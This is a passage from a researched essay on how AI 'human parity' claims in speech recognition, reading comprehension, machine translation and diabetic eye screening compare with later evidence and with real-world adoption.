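IBM compared its software with the best of three people, and picked that person after seeing the scores. The other two had error rates of 5.2% and 5.6% on Switchboard after their transcripts were checked, so IBM's software, at 5.5%, was more accurate than one of the three. On CallHome, all three people had error rates between 6.8% and 7.8%, far below the software's 10.3%, and Saon and colleagues called parity on those calls "a distant dream". The CallHome gap deserves more weight than the dispute over a few tenths of a point on Switchboard.

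Saon and colleagues also pointed out a flaw in the Switchboard test. Of its 40 speakers, 36 appear in the recordings that researchers use for training, some in as many as eight conversations, so the software could have learned their voices in advance. Stolcke and Droppo found that Microsoft's software had an average error rate of 7.5% on the four new speakers, compared with 5.9% on the familiar ones. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of these voices, showed almost the same gap, 7.7% compared with 6.0%. Four speakers are a very small sample, but these four were probably harder to understand.

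In August 2017, *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, equal to that of IBM's best transcriber. The new system combined seven others, and its additions included a language model that predicted the next words from the earlier conversation, including what the other person had said. The paper left CallHome to future work, so Microsoft had matched the careful transcribers only on the easier of the two tests. The journal version of the original 2016 paper, retitled *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, was more cautious than the original, describing transcription systems as "approximating human parity" when they have enough training data that resembles the test.

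### Equal error rates, different errors

Two transcripts with the same number of mistakes can differ in usefulness, so researchers also compared the mistakes themselves. Stolcke and Droppo found that Microsoft's software and the human transcribers tended to struggle with the same speakers, and that both made most of their mistakes on short words such as "and", "it" and "the". They also showed visitors at a speech-technology conference the correct text of an utterance beside the human and software versions, and asked which version came from a person. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing.

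Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, reanalysed the same transcripts. They could not reproduce the earlier error rates because the Microsoft researchers had not fully described how they cleaned up the text before scoring it. Counting "I'm" as two words instead of one is enough to change the result. Under the new scoring, the software still at least matched people, with error rates of 6.9% against 7.0% on Switchboard and 12.9% against 14.0% on CallHome.

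In the later comparison, however, people mostly left words out, while the software mostly wrote the wrong ones. On CallHome the software dropped 49% fewer words than the transcribers, but it was 80% more likely to misrecognise a content word, such as a noun or a verb. Many of the words that people left out were fillers and acknowledgements such as "uh-huh", which a professional may skip without harming the transcript. This difference did not show up in the earlier comparison, which listed the most frequent errors, because the most common words in English will be near the top of any such list. An omitted "uh-huh" matters much less than a wrong name to someone relying on the text, so when error rates are equal, the software's transcript is probably less useful than the person's.

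### Captions and transcripts after the claim

Live captions reached users soon after the parity claim. Huang demonstrated them during a talk in Seattle in 2016, and by August 2017 they were part of a Microsoft product called Presentation Translator. Captions can tolerate some errors because most of the audience can also hear the speaker. Microsoft said that month that its speech research was benefiting this product and Cortana, but it did not say that either ran the record-setting system.

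To replace paid transcribers, software has to compete with the transcripts they deliver. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) bought transcripts of the Switchboard test from human and automated transcription services in early 2022. They submitted whole recordings, as a customer would, whereas research systems usually receive audio already cut into utterances.

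| Service | Who transcribes | Word error rate | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| TranscribeMe, verbatim | People | 4.3% | $2.75 |
| Microsoft | Software | 4.5% | 3.3 cents |
| Rev.com | People | 4.8% | $1.25 |
| Amazon | Software | 5.0% | 4.8 cents |
| Google | Software | 6.4% | 7.2 cents |
| IBM, older model | Software | 9.7% | 4.0 cents |
| cielo24 | People | 11.7% | $2.00 |
| TranscribeMe, first draft | People | 13.0% | $0.79 |

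Microsoft's software scored between the two best human services and cost less than a thirtieth as much as either. The two lower-quality human transcripts at the bottom of the table did not label the speakers, so Faria and colleagues had to merge both sides of each call before scoring, which may have added errors.

These figures depend heavily on the scoring. Faria and colleagues had a linguist correct mistakes in the official answers, and stopped penalising software for leaving out words like "uh-huh". With the original answers and rules, the same Microsoft transcript had an error rate of 8.6%. The company's research system had reached 5.1% in 2017, so its commercial service still seems to have been behind five years later, although the research system had the advantage of audio already cut into segments. The scoring changes lowered the error rate by about four points, from 8.6% to 4.5%,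 which is far more than the 0.1-point margin behind the original parity claim.

The human services still did better on only one measure, the share of the words they wrote that were correct. This was over 97% for the two best services, compared with 96.4% for the best commercial software. The result fits Mansfield and colleagues' earlier finding that people omit words, while software gets them wrong.

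The sign of the lag therefore depends on what the product has to do:

| Event | Date | Lag from October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Google transcribes voicemail | 2009 | About −7 years |
| Apple launches Siri | 2011 | About −5 years |
| Android phones recognise speech with a neural network | August 2012 | −4 years 2 months |
| Amazon launches the Echo | November 2014 | −1 year 11 months |
| Live captions are in Presentation Translator | By August 2017 | At most +10 months |
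| Commercial software tests level with good human services | Early 2022 | About +5 years |

The last row gives the date of an accuracy test, not the date customers switched. That date could have been earlier if someone had run the test sooner. Accuracy on Switchboard isn't enough for customers to switch, because their recordings are rarely as clear as those calls.

### Recordings outside the benchmark

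The Switchboard speakers are native English speakers, mostly American, recorded separately with little background noise. Beaver collected results for speech that is harder to transcribe. Five major services had error rates of 14% to 18% on podcasts with native speakers in 2020, and cloud services had 10% to 14% on YouTube clips in June 2022. The YouTube rates are much lower than the 47.6% that Google's researchers reported in 2012, even allowing for different clips, but still about 1.7 to 2.4 times the rate in the parity claim. Average error rates were 32% to 59% for non-native speakers, depending on the service, and 78% to 89% for people with speech disorders.

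Error rates can also differ widely between groups of native speakers. Mansfield and colleagues cite *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, a 2020 study in which Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran several leading systems on structured interviews. The average error rate was more than 80% higher for Black speakers than for white speakers. Testing on Switchboard could not have revealed this gap, because its callers do not represent the present American population.

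Human baselines have similar gaps. Hannun notes that Baidu's human transcribers did worse on non-American accents, probably because most were used to American speech. Software that matched these transcribers on Indian or Scottish English would not necessarily match a transcriber from India or Scotland. Background noise raises people's error rates much less than software's.

Accents seem to be a smaller problem for recent systems. McGuire tested five of them in 2025 on recordings of people whose first language was Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Spanish or Vietnamese. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022 for anyone to download and run, had the lowest error rate on 2,400 sentences read aloud in English, at 5.4%. When 22 of the speakers told a story in their own words, the best system was RevAI, with an error rate of 6.3%. McGuire's measure is slightly more lenient than the word error rate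 because it counts inserted words in the total as well as among the errors, but the difference is small at these levels. Slower systems were not reliably more accurate, so the heavy computing behind the 2016 record no longer seems necessary for a good transcript.

Some of these systems also deliberately leave out fillers, repetitions and false starts to make the text easier to read. That suits meeting notes, but it is a fault in a language test or any other setting where someone needs to know exactly what the speaker said. In 2017 Microsoft had listed accents, noisy rooms and distant microphones as unsolved problems. McGuire's speakers were recorded one at a time in a laboratory, so the results address only accents.

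## Reading comprehension and translation, from the 2018 parity claims to everyday use

In early 2018 companies claimed human parity on two written-language tasks. Alibaba and Microsoft reported in January that their systems had outscored people at answering questions about a passage. In March Microsoft reported that its software translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Both technologies were already in products, as image and speech recognition had been. The later history of question answering is harder to date, because the search engines and chatbots that now answer the public's questions draw more on another kind of system than on the two from January.

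### How SQuAD scores an answer

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has 107,785 questions about 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the words that answered each one. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation falls under gravity, and the answer to "what causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". A system receives the paragraph and the question and has to pick out the answer, which always appears in the paragraph word for word.

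The benchmark has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the system's words that are in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the system included. Suppose the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and the system picks "movement of the monsoon trough". Its exact-match score is zero. Ignoring "the", two of the system's four words are in the reference answer, and it included both of the reference answer's words, so precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%.

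Those two answers came from different people. Each test question had at least three human answers, and Rajpurkar and colleagues scored the second as the human response, using the others as the answer key. They found that most mismatches were about how much text to include, as with the monsoon, and seldom about the answer itself. The human exact-match score therefore largely measures how often crowd workers highlight the same stretch of text.

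### The claims of January 2018

Stanford University's leaderboard lists human performance as 82.304% on exact match and 91.221% on F1. Microsoft's entry of 3 January 2018 scored 82.650% on exact match, and Alibaba's of 5 January scored 82.440%. The test has 9,533 questions, so Microsoft was ahead of the crowd workers by about 33 questions and Alibaba by about 13. Both entries combined several models. The companies' best single models that month scored below the human figure, at 79.9% and 80.4%. On F1, even the combined systems were more than two and a half points behind people.

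Alizila's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, an announcement on Alibaba's own news site, dated the company's score to 11 January and quoted its chief language scientist on "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), a Bloomberg story, reported that the system had answered more than 100,000 questions, which is roughly the size of the whole dataset, and most of that dataset is for training. The story also repeated Alibaba's account that Microsoft's result came a day later, although the leaderboard gives Microsoft's entry the earlier date.

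*Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, concluded that they were not. It quoted one of the test's creators as saying that "even elementary school reading comprehensions are harder". The crowd workers behind the human score worked quickly, with a recommended time of 24 seconds per question and pay of about six cents. Some of their apparent mistakes came from vague questions. Asked about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one worker chose "Edinburgh" and two chose "Scottish Parliament building", which lowered the human score although nobody had misread the passage.

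Researchers had reason to doubt SQuAD's human baseline before the press stories appeared. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival test, used a different method and reported a human F1 of 80.7% on SQuAD, compared with the 90.5% SQuAD's creators had found. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) wrote that scoring a single person's answer had probably underestimated human accuracy.

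Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, built a stronger human baseline by answering SQuAD questions themselves. Each participant practised on 500 questions, comparing their answers with the official ones to learn how much detail to include. They then answered about 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set, which is public and similar to the hidden test. Their average F1 was 95.1%, nearly four points above the crowd workers' score on the hidden test.

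| Human baseline | Score | When a system reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, exact match | 82.3% | January 2018 |
| Crowd workers, F1 | 91.2% | September 2018 |
| Practised researchers, F1 | 95.1% | May 2019 |

The parity date can thus vary by 16 months for the same task. The September date seems the fairest for ordinary readers, because a slightly longer answer does not count as a failure under F1.

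Declerck and colleagues, whose 2023 review of language benchmarks also covered SQuAD, found errors in the answer keys of other tests. For a question about what affects changes in an object's motion, the key accepted "mass of the object" but rejected "the object's mass". A person could get both right only by luck, while a system can sometimes learn accidental patterns that the training and test questions share. Declerck and colleagues concluded that no real evidence supported claims of superhuman language ability, but that without fairer experiments, nobody could claim that people were still better either.

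### What the questions left out

The answer to a SQuAD question is always in the paragraph, so a system can often find it by matching words and types. If a question begins with "when" and the paragraph contains only one date, the system can choose that date with little understanding.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested for such shortcuts six months before the parity claims. They took a paragraph and added a final sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the paragraph was John Elway. When they added a sentence about an invented quarterback, Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system changed its answer from Elway to Dean.

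Across sixteen published systems, average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. This was a severe test because Jia and Liang tried up to five versions of the added sentence on each system and counted the one that produced the lowest score. With one sentence chosen at random, the average was still only about 46%. People's F1 fell from 92.6% to 89.2% with the random sentence. It fell to 79.5% under the more severe test, mostly because five groups of people have five chances to make an unrelated mistake.

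The sixteen systems did not include the two record-holders of January 2018. Developers could also partly repair the weakness, since systems trained on distracting sentences of this type learned to ignore them. But the experiment showed that a system could score high on SQuAD and still mistake a similar sentence for a relevant one, which would be a serious fault in software that searches a contract or a medical file.

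In June 2018 Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that their accompanying paragraphs do not answer. Crowd workers wrote the questions to look answerable. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whale hunting and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A system asked for the name of the treaty should decline to answer, but the name of the act looks like a plausible answer. The best of three systems had an F1 of 66.3%, compared with 89.5% for people. A program that declined every question would have scored 48.9%.

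This benchmark had a more reliable human baseline, because Rajpurkar and colleagues collected nearly five answers per question and took a majority vote. Nine months after the benchmark's release, on 20 March 2019, a system from a Chinese laboratory passed the human score on both measures, with an F1 lead of 0.02 points. By June 2021 the best entry was almost four points ahead.

Miller and colleagues then changed the source of the passages. They had crowd workers write new questions about newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews, following the original SQuAD procedure as closely as they could, and tested more than 100 leaderboard systems on these questions.

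| Source of passages | Average fall in systems' F1 | Fall in people's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 points | 0.1 points |
| Reddit | 14.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 points | 3.0 points |

The best SQuAD system, XLNet, matched the practised researchers at 95.1% on the original benchmark. The two were level again on a fresh set of Wikipedia passages, so years of competing on the same test had not inflated the scores much. But the systems' ability depended on the kind of text much more than people's did. On product reviews, XLNet scored 81.7% and the researchers scored 92.1%.

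Systems that did better on SQuAD also did better on the new passages. Each extra point of F1 on SQuAD went with about 1.4 extra points on product reviews. A company choosing between two systems could therefore have used the leaderboard as a rough guide, even for text unlike Wikipedia. But it would have been wrong to assume that a system that matched people on SQuAD would also match them on the company's own documents.

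### Search engines and chatbots

The first reading comprehension products came before the 2018 parity claims. Alizila reported that Alibaba had used the underlying technology for several years to answer customers' questions during its 11 November shopping festival. Microsoft was already using earlier versions of its SQuAD models in the Bing search engine by January 2018. Google had been showing short extracts from web pages above its search results since 2014. In each case, a person who got a poor answer could read further or ask someone else.

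More specialised uses took longer. Microsoft's *News & features* describes a later project to adapt general question-answering models to specialised documents. The researchers had a demonstration system that answered questions about a Canadian government guidebook for new immigrants.

In October 2018 Google's researchers entered a system called BERT. They had first trained it on a large quantity of ordinary text by having it predict hidden words. This pretraining required no human-written questions or answers. A much shorter round of training then adapted the network to a particular task, such as SQuAD. BERT's F1 on SQuAD was 93.2%, about two points above the crowd workers. The effect was larger on SQuAD 2.0, where the best F1 was 77.1% in September 2018 and a single BERT model scored 83.1% in November. The system that passed the human score the following March was built on BERT. Quanta Magazine's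 *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* credits BERT with a revolution in how machines process language.

Google began using BERT in its search engine in October 2019, starting with English-language searches in the United States. It used the model mainly to interpret queries, including small words such as "to" and "for" that can reverse a query's meaning. Most users would have noticed only somewhat better results. The change reached a huge number of people without their deciding to adopt it, because they already used Google.

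OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Declerck and colleagues cite a study in which it scored 20% below the best systems on SQuAD 2.0, and on average 25% below specialised systems across a wide range of tasks. It was also below the human baseline on several SuperGLUE tasks. On one, which tests whether a sentence follows from another, it scored 85.2% and people scored 93.6%. ChatGPT had no extra training for these tests, and a system that replies in full sentences probably loses points when answers are scored against short extracts. But people could ask it anything in their own words, without supplying a paragraph that contained the answer, which the specialised systems did not allow and SQuAD did not test.

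AI answers in search are closer to the original task, because the software finds web pages and writes an answer from them. Google introduced AI Overviews to all American users in May 2024. Within days, people were sharing answers that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce and eating a small rock every day. The first came from an old joke on Reddit and the second from a satirical newspaper. In both cases the software found text that answered the question but didn't detect that it was a joke. Such answers would count as correct on SQuAD, which scores them only against the paragraph provided. SQuAD 2.0 also tests whether the paragraph contains an answer, but not whether that answer is true.

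The errors did little to slow the rollout. Google said in October 2024 that AI Overviews would have more than a billion users a month as it extended them to over 100 countries. By that count, the feature passed the threshold for widespread use within about five months of its US launch. As with BERT, the number mostly reflects how many people use Google, and some of them probably scroll past the overviews.

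| Event | Date | Lag from January 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's software answers shoppers' questions | Several years earlier | Negative |
| Google uses BERT in search | October 2019 | +1 year 9 months |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | +4 years 10 months |
| Google introduces AI Overviews in the United States | May 2024 | +6 years 4 months |
| AI Overviews pass 100 million regular users | By October 2024 | At most +6 years 9 months |

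The positive lags are useful only if the systems of January 2018 led to the later products. They did for Bing, at least in part, but general pretraining seems to have mattered far more for the other products. BERT overtook designs that researchers had spent two years refining for SQuAD, even though the same pretrained network could be adapted to many other tasks. ChatGPT was pretrained on a larger scale and then trained to respond to instructions, and it succeeded with the public despite scoring lower than specialized systems.

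SQuAD did give researchers a common test that made the advantage of pretraining obvious within weeks, which probably sped up the method's adoption. The benchmark can therefore help date when a new method began to show results. Measured from BERT's own score in October 2018, the lag to Google Search is one year, instead of 21 months when measured from January 2018. The January date has little meaning for ChatGPT, because people would not have had a chatbot any sooner if Alibaba and Microsoft had immediately put their record-setting systems into products.

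### Machine translation before and after the claim

Google Translate began in 2006, and Google said in April 2016 that it had more than 500 million users. The service then still relied on statistics about how people had translated short phrases. In September 2016 Google began replacing this method with a neural network that processes a whole sentence at once, starting with Chinese to English, the language pair for which Microsoft claimed parity 18 months later. Machine translation was thus in widespread use about two years before the parity claim.

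The new system's improvement over the old one was enough to justify its launch, although Google's paper on it was subtitled *Bridging the Gap between Human and Machine Translation*. On simple, isolated sentences, the neural network made fewer than half as many errors as the old system. People who want the gist of a foreign web page would rarely pay a translator, so without a flawed machine translation they would realistically have no translation at all.

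In March 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their system matched professionals at translating news stories. They also found it significantly better than non-professional translators recruited online. The second comparison has attracted less attention, though it may be more relevant to casual users, who might otherwise ask a bilingual friend.

The raters had judged one sentence at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk repeated the comparison with both isolated sentences and whole documents in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018). Raters saw a human and a machine translation and chose which conveyed the meaning better and which read more naturally. They preferred the human version more strongly when they could see the whole document.

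Some translation errors can't be spotted by looking at one sentence at a time. Chinese often omits the subject, so a translator has to work out from earlier sentences whether to write "he", "she" or "they". If a machine wrongly guesses "he", the English sentence still reads well, and only a reader who knows that the story is about a woman will spot the mistake. Similarly, if a machine translates a company's name in two different ways, each sentence is fine on its own, but the reader may think there are two companies. The 2018 claim could therefore be right about individual sentences but wrong about the full news stories that people read.

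Antonio Toral and colleagues raised two other problems in 2018. Professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did and were better at telling human from machine translations. The test also included text that people had translated into Chinese from English, which tends to be simpler than text written in Chinese. When the researchers looked only at stories originally written in Chinese, the evidence showed that the machine had not reached parity.

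Some of the same researchers combined these findings in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), which advises using professional translators as raters, showing them whole documents, and starting from text in its original language. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) applied similar standards to claims from a 2019 competition about three translation directions. It rejected the claims for English to Russian and German to English, but not the claim of parity for English to German.

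A larger study, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), had professionals who could see the full document mark individual errors in translations by the leading systems of 2020. They clearly preferred the human translations and ranked the systems quite differently from the crowd workers who had judged the official competition. Crowd workers may be adequate for detecting large differences in quality, but not the small ones that a parity claim depends on.

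All these results concern specialised translation systems built between 2018 and 2020. General-purpose language models have since overtaken many such systems, as also happened in reading comprehension, and in 2024 they won most of the language pairs in the same annual competition. The newer models can also take in a long document at once, which removes one cause of the errors that Läubli and colleagues described. The old rebuttals are still good evidence that the 2018 claim was premature, but they are a poor guide to what machines can do in 2026.

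### Translators' work

Much machine translation does not replace human translators. Social networks and shopping sites, for example, automatically translate posts and reviews that hardly anyone would have paid a person to translate. Among paying customers, one common arrangement is post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft for less than the price of a full translation. This keeps the translator but can reduce the hours of work and the pay per page.

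Machines can therefore affect jobs well before they work unsupervised. In a 2025 study, *Lost in Translation*, the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared local labour markets in the United States and found that translators' employment grew more slowly where Google Translate use had risen faster. Comparisons between places cannot fully rule out other causes, such as differences in the local industries that hire translators.

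The data run from 2010 to 2023, so most of the period came before ChatGPT, and much of it before Microsoft's parity claim. If the estimate is right, machine translation was already reducing demand for translators while professionals could still easily tell its output from their own. Customers deciding whether to hire a translator weigh the extra quality against the extra cost, so they may choose a free translation long before it is as good as a professional's.

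## Medical images, 2016 to 2026: early parity, approval and slow uptake

A clinic that wants software to read medical images generally needs a regulator's permission, an insurer willing to pay, and someone to accept liability for mistakes, whereas anyone can choose a free machine translation over a paid one. The early steps went quickly in diabetic eye screening. A system built by Google researchers matched ophthalmologists in November 2016, and in April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised another company's system to work without a doctor. But from 2021 to 2023, AI accounted for only about one in 45 cases of diabetic eye imaging in a large set of American health records.

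Radiology has far more AI products, and American hospitals are still short of radiologists. Wide use can also come too early, as it did in mammography. By 2010 radiologists were using an older kind of software on most American mammograms, although large studies found that it did not help them detect more cancers.

### Google's eye-disease study

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but treatment works well if doctors catch the disease early, so most guidelines recommend screening every year. A common method is to photograph the retina and have a trained reader look for signs such as tiny haemorrhages.

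Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a convolutional neural network on 128,175 retinal photographs. Each photograph had three to seven grades from a group of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees. Starting from weights learned on ImageNet improved the network's results, and the final system averaged the outputs of ten networks.

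For each photograph, the system estimates the probability that the patient needs a referral, and someone chooses the threshold for referring. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test catches. It also lowers specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. On 8,788 photographs from American screening sites, a threshold set to match the specificity of ophthalmologists gave a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 98.1%. A lower threshold, meant for screening, gave a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 93.4%.

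Eight ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and their results were close to the range of trade-offs the system could reach. The natural date for parity is 29 November 2016, when Gulshan and colleagues published this comparison online, though they did not use the word.

The answer key was the majority opinion of those same eight doctors. This helped each doctor a little, because their own vote counted towards the key, but it also penalised any doctor who was the only one to notice a subtle sign of disease. All eight agreed on only 19.6% of the photographs that the majority would have referred.

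The main results also left out 1,158 photographs, about 12% of the total, that were too unclear to grade, although a clinic could not ignore those patients. When Gulshan and colleagues counted these photographs as referrals, specificity at the screening threshold was 84.0%. They wrote that the system could not replace a full eye examination, and that more research was needed to find out whether it would work in a clinic and improve patients' care.

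### A trial in primary care

The first authorised product was IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, from a company led by Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist and computer scientist at the University of Iowa. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training, and the software immediately flagged any that needed to be retaken.

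The trial set a demanding standard by comparing the software's results with those of human graders who had better pictures. Expert photographers took separate stereoscopic pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's did, and a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them.

Among the 819 patients with complete results, the software caught 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the company had discussed with the FDA beforehand. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory, about ten points higher than in the clinic. Another 40 patients had no grading from the Wisconsin centre. If the software had been wrong about every one of them, its sensitivity would have been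 80.7%.

The trial tested the software against fixed targets, not against doctors, so it was not a test of parity. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked directly into the eye had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%, measured against the same grading scale. If those figures are typical, the software was better than the examination it would replace, even with its lower score. But Abràmoff had a financial interest in the product, and comparing separate studies gives much weaker evidence than testing doctors and software on the same patients.

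The share of the software's positive results that are correct also depends on how common the disease is among a clinic's patients. In the trial, nearly a quarter of participants had the disease, and 73% of positive results were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only about half would be correct in a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease. Hanhart, Celi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, put the share at 12% to 51% for typical screening populations. A false positive sends the patient to an eye specialist for an unnecessary examination but does not lead straight to treatment.

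In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. The software replaces the clinician's reading only in a narrow set of cases. It may examine only adults with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it must reject poor photographs and refer those patients to a specialist. Many of its patients would not otherwise have seen an eye doctor, since fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye exams as often as recommended.

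### Payment without much use

American clinics bill insurers using standard codes, and for almost three years there was no code for an AI eye reading. Code 92229 took effect in January 2021. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then set a national price for these readings, its first for an autonomous AI system, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues, 2022).

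Shah, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in the US*, measured what happened next. They searched the records of almost five million people with diabetes at 62 healthcare organisations for the new code and for older codes covering other eye imaging. Their short report in JAMA Ophthalmology is the origin of a widely repeated figure of "under 5%", which some later writers have misunderstood. Jukić, Pavan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, for example, write that fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI-based screening. That figure is actually the share who had any of the eye imaging in the study, with or without AI. The numbers in Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, show how far apart the two are:

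| Share | What it measures | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | Diabetic patients with any of the eye imaging, 2019 to 2023 | 209,673 of 4,959,890 |
| 2.2% | Imaging cases since 2021 that used AI | 3,440 of 154,136 |
| 0.07% | All diabetic patients in the database who had an AI reading | 3,440 of 4,959,890 |

The published version of the last figure is 0.09%, perhaps because it leaves out patients with no records after 2020. Even the 4.2% does not measure how many people had their eyes checked, because eye doctors often examine diabetic patients without ordering separate pictures.

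AI use hardly grew after the code arrived, going from 58 per 100,000 diabetic patients in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023. Over the same two years, use of remote imaging read by people rose 185%.

That contrast makes some of the usual explanations less convincing. Eyes On Eyecare's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system* quotes researchers who blame low payments and the cost of cameras and computer systems. But it also reports that the AI code paid $40.28 in 2023, compared with $29.14 when a physician read the image and $17.35 when other staff did. (*AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, by the consultancy Manatt, gives $45.75 for the AI code.) Human-read imaging also needs a camera. The software's price may use up the extra payment, and many clinics probably already had an arrangement with a reader and saw little reason to change it.

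The health records are not a representative sample of the country. More than 80% of the patients examined with AI lived in the South, so a few organisations may account for most of the use. Hanhart and colleagues cite the manufacturer's report that over 1,000 clinics have IDx-DR, but overall use could still be low if many of them rarely switch it on.

Insurance claims also show low use. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers every type of AI service with its own billing code, including eye screening. Between 2018 and 2023, 8,272 of about 16 million privately insured adults received one. Three-quarters of the services were of one type, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan. Annual use grew twentyfold, from 335 services to 6,939. Manatt found a similar rise among Medicare patients, from 2,582 people in 2018 to 104,769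 in 2023, although a clinical trial at the Mayo Clinic may explain much of the increase in 2023. Neither count includes software that hospitals pay for themselves, as they do for most radiology AI.

Patients seem to benefit when clinics use the eye software. In a randomised trial of young people with diabetes, everyone offered AI screening during an ordinary appointment completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) covered 3,745 adults at Johns Hopkins clinics. The researchers found that African-American patients were more likely to reach an eye specialist after the clinics introduced the software, but described the analysis as exploratory.

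By 2026 the FDA had authorised three such systems, and the American Diabetes Association's standards of care accepted them for screening. *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics* (Cruz, Limaye and Christopher, 2026) still describes adoption in routine practice as limited.

### Thai clinics and national screening programmes

Google first tested its system in ordinary clinics in Thailand, where about 200 retinal specialists serve 4.5 million people with diabetes. Half of the specialists practise in Bangkok, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, while most patients live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually work. Nurses in the national programme photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away. A result could take ten weeks, while the software could in principle give one in ten minutes.

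Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* says the visits took place over eight months. The MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. It told those patients to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also delayed results. One nurse said that a clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

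These problems had little to do with how well the software read a clear picture. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software caught 91.4% of the cases that threatened sight, and the retina specialists who checked its work caught 84.8%. Specificity was nearly the same, at 95.4% and 95.5%. The software was at least as accurate as specialists under real clinic conditions, and Thailand badly needed more specialists, but the clinics still had trouble using it.

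A country with an organised screening programme already has cameras, trained photographers and a route to treatment. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes England's programme, which began in 2003 and was screening 2.2 million people a year by 2017–18. Up to three human graders checked each patient's pictures. By 2009–10, diabetic retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults there. The United States has no equivalent programme.

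Scotland added automated triage, using an earlier kind of software, to its programme in 2011, five years before Google's study. Singapore has since deployed a deep learning system, SELENA+, across the country. In both countries, the software reduces the graders' work, but people still grade some of the images.

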